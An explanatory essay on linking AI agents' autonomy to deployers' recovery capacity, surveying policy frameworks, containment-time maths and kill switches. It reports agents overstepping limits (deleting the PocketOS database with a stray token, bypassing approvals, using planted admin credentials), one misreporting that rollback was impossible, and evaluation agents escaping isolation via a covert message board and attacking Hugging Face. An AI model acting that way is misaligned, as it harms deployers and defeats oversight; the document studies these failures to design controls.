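# Tying an AI agent's permitted autonomy to its deployer's ability to recover from failure

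## What a recovery condition on AI agents would require

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages, making payments or changing a database. An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which of those actions it may take without a person approving each one. The model's performance in tests is the obvious basis for that decision. A recovery condition also tests the organisation, allowing the agent to do more on its own only if the organisation has shown that it can stop the agent and repair the damage after a failure.

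### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that sells software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live copy those firms were working from. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

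According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which companies use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed the deletion of production data. A single command deleted the volume in nine seconds, and no confirmation was required. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the command deleted them too.

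Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its standing rules, quoted in Crane's post, included a ban on destructive commands in git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies the case from an insurer's side, adds that the agent reportedly had instructions to stay away from production. These instructions were written in a prompt, and no access control enforced them.

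PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Crane restored it, then spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while people arrived to collect cars. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover more. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the customer had recovered all of it. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets any up, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

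According to Abdelwahab, a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. If the same agent made the same mistake today, PocketOS should be able to reverse it almost immediately.

### Capability, permission and repair

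The agent was able to delete the volume but did not have permission to. On its own, PocketOS could repair only as much as a three-month-old backup and a lot of manual work allowed. Separate terms are therefore needed for what an agent can do, what it is permitted to do, and how much damage its deployer can repair without outside help.

*Capability* is what an agent is technically able to do. It depends partly on the model and partly on what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the action space: the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. A forgotten token enlarged the Cursor agent's action space without anyone intending it.

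*Permitted autonomy* means the actions an agent is authorized to take without a person approving each one. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for use inside the oil company ExxonMobil. They compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a task but must still ask first. At PocketOS, nothing stopped the agent when it acted without asking. Leung and colleagues give the company zero out of three for its control boundary because they count a limit only where authentication, access rights or the software environment enforces it.

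Experiments on databases have produced the same behaviour on a small scale. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's credential in a table and gave agents accounts with few privileges. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the credential and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. This was rare overall, but the model Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across it. A recovery condition would therefore need access controls that enforce the agent's permissions, because changing those permissions only on paper would not change what the agent can access.

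The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. Here that is PocketOS, while Anthropic developed the model. The deployer's *recovery capacity* is its ability to detect an agent's failure, stop it, and restore what the agent damaged or compensate for it. Two measures would matter most. Containment time is the time until neither the agent nor anything it set in motion can do further harm. Reversal coverage is the share of the possible harm that the deployer can undo and has tested undoing.

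PocketOS is an awkward case for this definition because all its data came back, but from a backup that it did not control and had not known it could count on. Kaya and colleagues describe two similar recoveries. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to the founder of SaaStr, a business software community, and told him that a rollback was impossible, but it worked. In February 2026 an agent deleted the database of the website DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots, and the data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. Each time, the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach. The proposed rule gives a deployer credit for such a layer only if the deployer has demonstrated in advance that it can recover, not if it discovers afterwards that a supplier happened to have a copy.

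The dependence on set-up extends well beyond databases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on its deployment as well as its model. They worked from press reports and sorted autonomy into two bands, low and high, so their evidence shows that deployment matters but not how much.

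### The lowest of three limits

In plain words, the rule allows an agent as much autonomy as its competence, the stakes of the task and the deployer's demonstrated recovery capacity all support, and no more. For a given agent, task and deployer:

$$P = \min(C, S, R)$$

$P$, $C$, $S$ and $R$ are levels of autonomy on one scale, which runs from an agent that only makes proposals to an agent that works alone towards a goal. $P$ is the level the agent is permitted. $C$ is the highest level at which tests show the agent doing this kind of work reliably. $S$ is the highest level acceptable for a task with this much at risk. $R$ is the highest level at which this deployer has shown it can contain and repair the agent's failures.

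Because the rule takes the minimum of the three values, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for another, as it could if the rule averaged them. If a deployer's $R$ is the lowest, using a better model raises $C$ but does not increase the agent's permitted autonomy. Similarly, good backups do not justify letting an unreliable agent work unsupervised.

Zheng and colleagues use part of this structure. In their framework, capability sets a ceiling, and a risk review determines how far below it the agent should operate. The review covers reversibility, potential impact and accountability. A recovery condition would make recovery a separate limit rather than one factor in the review.

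That risks counting the same thing twice, since a mistake that someone can undo in ten minutes also has lower stakes. The two limits stay separate only if $S$ describes how large the task's harm could be and who would bear it, regardless of who performs the task, and $R$ describes the deployer.

$R$ also has to vary with the type of action. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository as reversible and its commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible, and the same company might use agents for both. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with no credit carried over from one class to another. Under that approach, a deployer's ability to restore its code in seconds would not count towards letting an agent issue refunds.

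### Two deployers with the same model

Suppose two firms run the same model, with the same tools, to merge duplicate customer records in a live database, and the agent's autonomy can be set at one of four levels. At level 0, the agent only proposes changes. At level 1, it makes each change after a person approves it. At level 2, it makes changes without prior approval, and a person reviews them daily. At level 3, it works alone and reports only exceptions.

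The first firm keeps backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open. Last month it staged a faulty merge, cut off the agent within five minutes and restored the records within forty. The second firm keeps its backups on the same volume as the data and has never tried to restore one. With invented numbers, the rule gives:

| Limit | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competence ($C$) | 2 | 2 |
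| Stakes ($S$) | 3 | 3 |
| Demonstrated recovery ($R$) | 3 | 1 |
| **Permitted autonomy ($P$)** | **2** | **1** |

If a better model then raises $C$ to 3, the first firm may move its agent up to level 3. The second firm's agent stays at level 1 until the firm moves its backups and shows that they work.

Kaya and colleagues measured how much difference such preparation makes by running 22 scripted mistakes, with no model involved, against four relational databases. Where they had set up the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, restoring from it undid every loss of protected rows. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that a mistake had created survived the restore.

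They then tested agents on nine database systems with no added backups. Protected rows were permanently lost in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, the highest rate, and in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. Loss rates varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%. These were small models, and in more than half of the trials with a loss, the only loss was a backup copy of one table, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a leading model would perform in a real company. The results do suggest that competence and recovery each affect the outcome, which is why the formula keeps both.

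### Three forms the rule could take

A deployer could adopt a recovery condition as internal policy, a customer or insurer could write one into a contract, or a legislature or regulator could require one by law. The choice determines who can enforce the condition, and therefore whom it protects. For example, the people who came to collect cars that Saturday were not PocketOS's customers and had no say in where it kept its backups.

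Something close to the rule already exists in internal policy. One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at level 4 of 5, but the company runs it at level 3, under supervision, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. They add that an organisation could start such a system at level 2, where it only recommends, then raise its level as the organisation's "rollback infrastructure" matures, or lower it if conditions change. This is a recovery condition in outline, but the framework specifies no restore time and no test for earning the higher level. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that operate networks and IT systems, contains a similar rule, also qualitative, that allows more autonomy only with stronger approval gates, rollback triggers and audit records. AWS, Amazon's cloud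 business, recommends recovery drills to customers who run agents, but this guidance is voluntary.

Insurance contracts contain a similar rule. Leung and colleagues note that cyber and data-restoration policies commonly require the policyholder to isolate its backups, a condition that PocketOS's volume backups would have failed. This condition affects whether the insurer pays, but it doesn't limit the agent's permissions. Insurers may not be ready to write more detailed terms. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for approval to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. The law firm Fenwick reports that other insurers are adding explicit AI terms to their policies. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI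 Agents*, which gives an actuary's view of the market, describes the pricing of agent risk as unsettled.

A customer could also ask for certification. Cursor holds one, AIUC-1, which requires tests at least every quarter. Cursor's evaluation covered how the agent handles destructive actions such as deleting data. But because the certification applies to the product, it doesn't establish whether a company using Cursor can restore its own database.

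Existing law affects agents mostly through record-keeping and liability. The EU's AI Act, as Leung and colleagues summarise it, requires risk management, logging and technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted on its own, according to *Agent Liability and Insurance* (2026). As described here, none of these provisions ties an agent's permissions to what its deployer can repair, although liability gives a deployer a financial reason to restrict an agent whose mistakes it could not put right.

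## How agents' permissions are set today

Liability leaves each deployer to choose its own agents' permissions. Several schemes offer a method for choosing, and other rules restrict the model before any deployer can use it. Most of these schemes and rules measure something other than the deployer's ability to recover from failure.

### Thresholds on the model

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, or of computing power used in training, at which extra safeguards or restrictions begin. Developers of the most advanced models set thresholds in their safety policies, and the EU's AI Act sets one in law.

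The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its four thresholds cover help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with developing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people already rely on, and the automation of research in sensitive fields. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its safeguards against known weapons include classifiers that block dangerous requests, and bug bounties paid to people who find ways round the safeguards.

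OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could open up new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

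Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the Act and for state laws in California and New York.

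The case for thresholds is strong where the possible harm is extreme. They apply before deployment, so they can keep a dangerous ability out of use before it harms anyone. They also apply to every deployer. A recovery condition relies on a deployer that wants to undo its agent's mistakes, and someone using a model to build a weapon has no wish to undo the harm. Safeguards in the model restrict that person as well as careful customers, without anyone having to inspect each customer.

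The protection this gives depends on the developers' commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy, rewritten in February 2026, now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

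A deployer's ability to recover plays almost no part in these thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage, which depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do, comes closest to including it. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. As part of the argument for safety, Anthropic suggests showing that a model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, and adds that irreversible would generally mean unnoticed. For now it expects the threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies, where the developer is also the deployer, so its suggested measures, which also include monitoring and code review, examine a deployer. But these measures aim to prevent or catch sabotage, and none tests whether the deployer could restore what the sabotage damaged.

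### Five roles for the user

A threshold also does not determine how much an agent should do alone once a customer has it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. The paper points out that many company policies tested whether a model could complete a long task, such as earning money, by itself. A pass-or-fail test of this kind separates an agent that can do so from one that needs a user to click "approve" once, even though their risks in practice are similar.

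Their own scheme grades autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate it with one agent and one request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the planning and most of the work, while the agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. A collaborator shares the work and can take over any of the agent's tasks. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent but gives it direction, and can pause it and have it redo a step. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, for instance at a login screen, or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

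The user has fewer ways to correct a failure as the agent's autonomy rises. At the top level, the off-switch would stop the agent but would not undo an email or payment it had already sent.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the levels enforceable. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with evidence that the agent never acts above a given level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that model, set of tools and operating environment. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

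They also sketch a way to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it belongs at the observer level. If not, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the threshold. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure measures how little help an agent needs to succeed. It does not cover what the user could repair after a failure, and the certificate goes to the developer. Two firms running the same certified agent in the same kind of environment could therefore give it the same autonomy, even if only one had working backups.

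### Capability as a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues credit the five roles with clarity but object that the scheme has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what could follow from its actions. Their framework for ExxonMobil, published in July 2026, supplies one. It uses two scales:

| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | Allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, like a pattern-recognition model | Does one task each time a person invokes it |
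| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Recommends, and a person carries out the work |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and finishes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Makes and executes decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

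An agent's capability rating caps its autonomy at the same number, so an agent rated C4 may operate at A4 at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, using the questionnaires from ExxonMobil's existing reviews of AI projects. If not, they consider a lower level. Most applications are acceptable at A1, where a person keeps full control. The few exceptions need a redesign before deployment.

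The agent that repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's drilling data, rated C4 but held at A3, shows how the reviewers reason. It consists of a supervising program and four specialised sub-agents, each of which would rate only C3 alone. The whole system rates C4 because it chains their work together to find a gap, diagnose the cause in the job logs, and start a job that fills it. ExxonMobil ruled out A4 because it was unwilling to let such jobs run unsupervised on data that production depends on. It accepted A3 because people can check the results against the true data, each sub-agent reasons over only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible.

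The paper gives little support for the claim of reversibility, which is the part that bears on recovery. Zheng and colleagues also warn that an unsupervised job could introduce errors silently. The company can undo such an error only after somebody notices it, and the paper gives no figures for how long either step takes.

A second ExxonMobil agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The company holds it at A2, one level below its C3 rating, so that it only gives advice. This is partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. ExxonMobil's reviewers thus consider whether repair is possible for a kind of action, but the framework does not require the company to demonstrate a repair.

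The framework requires less reversibility as autonomy rises, whereas a recovery condition would require, at the highest levels, the most proof that the deployer can repair failures. At A3, every action needs a person's approval, a way back to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the harm. At A4 the agent may take irreversible actions, and at A5 it works without routine reversibility. For A4 and A5, Zheng and colleagues rely on careful design beforehand and expect companies to grant these levels selectively, with much stronger safeguards.

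In the OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a person approve actions such as large, irreversible payments. They argue that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. This links permission to reversibility, but they do not specify how easy the reversal has to be or who should test it.

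### A separate authorization for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, puts an agent's permissions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document that covers one deployment. A company that uses the same agent in two workflows would write two profiles, since the agent might only read records in one and send payments in the other.

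A profile's seven sections cover the agent's purpose, the systems and data around it, its authority, the technical controls that enforce its limits, the evidence for releasing it, its monitoring, and the approvals. The authority section includes a register of consequential actions, where the company records why each action matters, whether it is reversible, who must approve it, and where to escalate a problem.

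The company completes the profile in three phases, each ending in a gate. In the design phase, it defines the agent's authority, assigns a risk tier and plans the controls. The deployment owner and a separately named risk owner must both approve the draft to pass the first gate. In the second phase, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, an environment that resembles production but prevents irreversible actions. To pass the second gate, the company must show that the controls work in production and that the agent meets the thresholds for its risk tier. It must also have monitoring running and the required approvals on record. The third phase lasts as long as the agent runs. Incidents and scope changes trigger a new review, and the agent gains authority only when new evidence supports it.

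Before release, engineers must test the deployer's ability to recover from failure by pausing the agent, revoking its access and rolling back its changes in the environment where it will run. The World Economic Forum also expects the organisation to be able to revert workflows "without delay". PocketOS would have struggled to pass these tests if they had been carried out properly.

But the playbook sets no time limit for the rollback and no minimum share of the agent's actions that it must cover. A company that needs a day to restore its records could pass as easily as one that needs ten minutes. The rules for expanding an agent's authority set neither requirement. Each company chooses its own thresholds and could include a restore time, but the playbook's examples concern the agent's work, such as its accuracy and the time it saves.

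A scheme for network and IT operations has more room for numbers. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes an "assurance contract" for each of four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only reads to one that continuously makes and checks its own changes. Each contract lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it cannot bypass, its rollout and rollback duties, and its budgets for cost, time and risk. For a proposed network change $\Delta$, the survey suggests this score:

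$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, and Novelty estimates how far the change departs from those known to be safe. Coverage here means how thoroughly tests exercise the parts the change touches, not reversal coverage. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. The agent may make the change only if it complies with policy, passes verification and scores no higher than the limit for the agent's level.

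The score does not include recovery, so a faster rollback would not lower a change's risk or widen the agent's permissions. Rollback is a separate duty in the contract, and at the highest level it must be automatic. That level's success criteria include a shorter average repair time, but this appears to mean the time the agent takes to fix network faults. It could fall even if the agent's own mistakes remained slow to repair. The survey presents the contract as a template and lets each operator choose the weights and limits.

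### What the incident record adds

The schemes that start from the deployment assume that how a company sets up an agent affects what happens when it fails. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in two public collections of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in total when they took a snapshot on 17 June 2026. They searched the records by product name, tag and title, and checked each of the 950 candidates they found against the linked news reports. They discarded 255, for example because the system was not an agent or had caused no harm.

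The researchers then sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents counted under more than one. They rated autonomy as low in 453 incidents, where a user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high in 242, where the agent took the lead. Two researchers coded 139 incidents independently and agreed closely on autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

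Three of the 12 kinds directly concern recovery. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed. For instance, a director of AI alignment at Meta told an agent several times from her phone to stop deleting her email, but it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. In another 42, the people affected could not undo the harm or obtain a remedy. One agent clearing a project's temporary files erased a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

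All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy, so Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures without removing them. At low autonomy, the thing to repair is usually an output, such as a false statement about someone, while at high autonomy it is an action the agent has taken.

A control can be in place and still fail to restrict an agent. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated an environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An authorization profile that only listed the two-person rule would have looked sound, which is a reason to test controls with the agent's actual credentials.

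The counts don't show how often agents fail, because news reports over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-speaking countries, and companies rarely publish failures they catch internally. When the researchers sampled 280 of the records their search had left out, they found 23 more incidents that belonged in the study, all of which fitted the existing 12 kinds. Most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later years of the 2016 to 2026 period, so some of the differences may be due to newer products.

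A more serious limit is that the study's evidence cannot separate the deployment's effect from the model's, although its main conclusion is that both matter. Wang and colleagues compared incidents involving different systems. They did not run one model on one task under two configurations, although they recommend that future evaluations do so. The database trials by Kaya and colleagues come closer to that design because they varied both the model and the database.

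### How near each scheme comes to a number

No scheme here sets a numerical requirement for recovery, although several already require a judgement or a test that a figure could make stricter.

| Scheme | What it measures | How recovery enters | What a numerical requirement would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The model's ability or training compute | Barely, through the detection of sabotage | A test of deployers |
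| Five user roles | How much the user takes part | Through the user's power to pause or stop the agent | A measure of repair |
| ExxonMobil framework | Capability, then risk | Reviewers judge whether actions are reversible | A restore time and a test for each level |
| Assurance contract | Tools, evidence, checks and budgets | Rollback is a duty at the higher levels | Limits on rollback time and on what it may leave unrepaired |
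| World Economic Forum profile | One deployment's authority, controls and evidence | The company must test rollback before release | A pass mark for that test |

Numerical thresholds and limits are common in other parts of these schemes. The AI Act sets a compute threshold, and part of Anthropic's test for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. The World Economic Forum suggests that companies cap what an agent may spend. Banks already have to state the longest disruption to an important service that they can tolerate.

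Choosing a figure for agents would be harder, partly because the public record lacks the necessary data. According to Wang and colleagues, neither incident collection records whether an outcome could be undone or how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm. A regulator that wanted to base a maximum containment time on past failures would first have to collect those details.

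## Containment time

Containment time is the first figure a recovery condition would have to set. The clock starts at the agent's first harmful action. Before the clock can stop, the deployer has to notice the failure, decide to intervene, stop the agent, and halt whatever the agent has already passed on, such as queued jobs, delegated credentials and tasks given to other agents:

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} + T_{\text{halt}}$$

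$T_{\text{halt}}$ is the time remaining after the agent itself has stopped. A deployer that started the clock at the alert could hide slow detection.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

One of the best-documented cases of slow containment involved ordinary trading software, not AI. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

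The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. Power Peg was originally designed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. Knight moved that check to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders even after it had filled the request.

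The router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. They produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building in one of the firm's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

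They looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, so Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, and little of it detecting the problem, though the SEC does not give a breakdown. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it. The SEC found that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do so, and penalised the firm under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading. Certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups did shut down automatically when they passed a loss limit.

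### Noticing and deciding

An alert shortens containment time only if somebody acts on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July, agents from these evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

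Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The June alert suggests that it is also hard to judge how serious a strange event is while it is still small.

The decision also takes longer if nobody has prepared for it. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone ordering a shutdown needs to know: where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The paper is for policymakers, but a company faces the same questions and can settle who controls each switch, and how to reach them at night, before an incident.

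The deployer also has to decide who may order the agent to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to, having only changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop commands therefore need authentication. They also need to work through controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass, which matters more for agents that hinder their own containment.

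Software can make the decision instead, but some products leave it to a person. Okta, which sells systems for managing logins and access, offers a kill switch for AI agents that an administrator has to operate by hand. Policy violations and unusual behaviour do not trigger it. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. For a deployer that relies on this switch, containment time includes the time it takes to find an administrator. An automatic trigger would remove that delay, but whenever it misfired it would stop agents that were working properly.

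### What keeps running after the agent stops

Stopping an agent usually means ending its process (the running program). By then the agent may have asked other programs to act for it, and those programs can continue after it stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator successfully cancels the task and revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. But the queue accepted the job before the cancellation, so a worker program elsewhere can still pick it up and act on the reservation.

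Each step gives the operator some information, and Zhu and Wang set out how much:

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What could still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | The underlying work, tasks created from it and messages already sent |
| The process exits | That one process has ended | Remote tasks, timers, queued jobs and credentials it left behind |
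| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it and operations that a provider has already accepted |

Revoking an agent's credentials is a natural way to stop it, and Okta's switch similarly prevents the agent from obtaining new tokens. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revocation does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Only the service carrying out the request can prevent its effect. If the connection times out before the service responds, the deployer may not know whether the request went through.

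The same problem appears inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan wrote very small workflows that used no AI model and recorded when each action took effect. In all six frameworks, some action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled, often because a tool was running on a separate thread that the framework could not interrupt.

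Approval gates also failed to stop some actions. Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action, but in each of them another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop it. Khan's tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in real companies, and a late action after a cancellation is normally a single action already in progress. Still, a deployer that stopped timing its drill when the screen showed "cancelled" would record too short a time.

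Zhu and Wang propose a stricter end point. The operator withdraws the agent's authority centrally, then every outside service that could still act blocks work under the old authority and accounts for whatever it accepted earlier. The result is stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate, and a timeout or missing evidence counts as indeterminate. In their tests, a job scheduled before the shutdown still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority centrally. Blocking at the service stopped it, even after a restart. The tests were small and involved no real provider, and the method depends on a complete list of the services to check.

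Under this approach, containment time ends at the last confirmation. If a service offers no way to confirm, the containment time is unknown and should not count toward meeting a recovery condition. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes records that would supply much of the evidence: how long a revocation took to spread, which actions finished before it, and what remains exposed. If the revocation takes longer than a declared limit, people take over the incident.

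The conditions for a failure can survive a shutdown. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the software repository that the agents had turned into a message board, but newly started agents built another within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

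### From minutes to permissions

Containment time bears on permissions because an agent that is going wrong does damage at a certain rate until somebody contains it. In the simplest case:

$$L \approx r \times w \times \ell \times T$$

$L$ is the loss before containment, $r$ is the number of actions per minute, $w$ is the share of them that are wrong, $\ell$ is the average loss from a wrong action, and $T$ is the containment time in minutes. If the deployer sets a maximum loss $L_{\max}$, the formula gives the fastest rate at which the agent may act without approval:

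$$r_{\max} = \frac{L_{\max}}{w \times \ell \times T}$$

Suppose a retailer's agent issues refunds, 5% of them are wrong, and each wrong refund costs £40. The average loss is then £2 per refund ($0.05 \times 40$). If the retailer will accept a loss of £1,000 in any one failure and containment takes 15 minutes, the agent may issue about 33 refunds a minute, since $1{,}000 / (2 \times 15) \approx 33$. If containment takes 2 minutes, it may issue 250 a minute.

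In both cases the agent issues 500 refunds before containment, and 25 of them are wrong. Faster containment lets the agent issue those 500 sooner. A retailer that could not shorten its containment time could enforce the same limit by making the agent pause after every 500 refunds until someone has checked them.

#### Which containment time to use

A deployer's containment time will vary between failures, and the average can be much shorter than the time needed to contain the failures that matter most. Suppose nine failures in ten take 2 minutes to contain and the tenth takes an hour. The average is 7.8 minutes, and a limit based on it would allow about 64 refunds a minute. At that rate, the retailer would lose about £7,700 in the hour-long failure.

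The average containment time is useful for setting an annual budget, because over many failures the losses in this example would average £1,000 each. But a limit on the loss from any one failure has to hold when containment is slow too, so it is better based on a high percentile, such as the 95th, the time within which 95% of failures are contained. In this example the 95th percentile is an hour, which allows only about eight refunds a minute.

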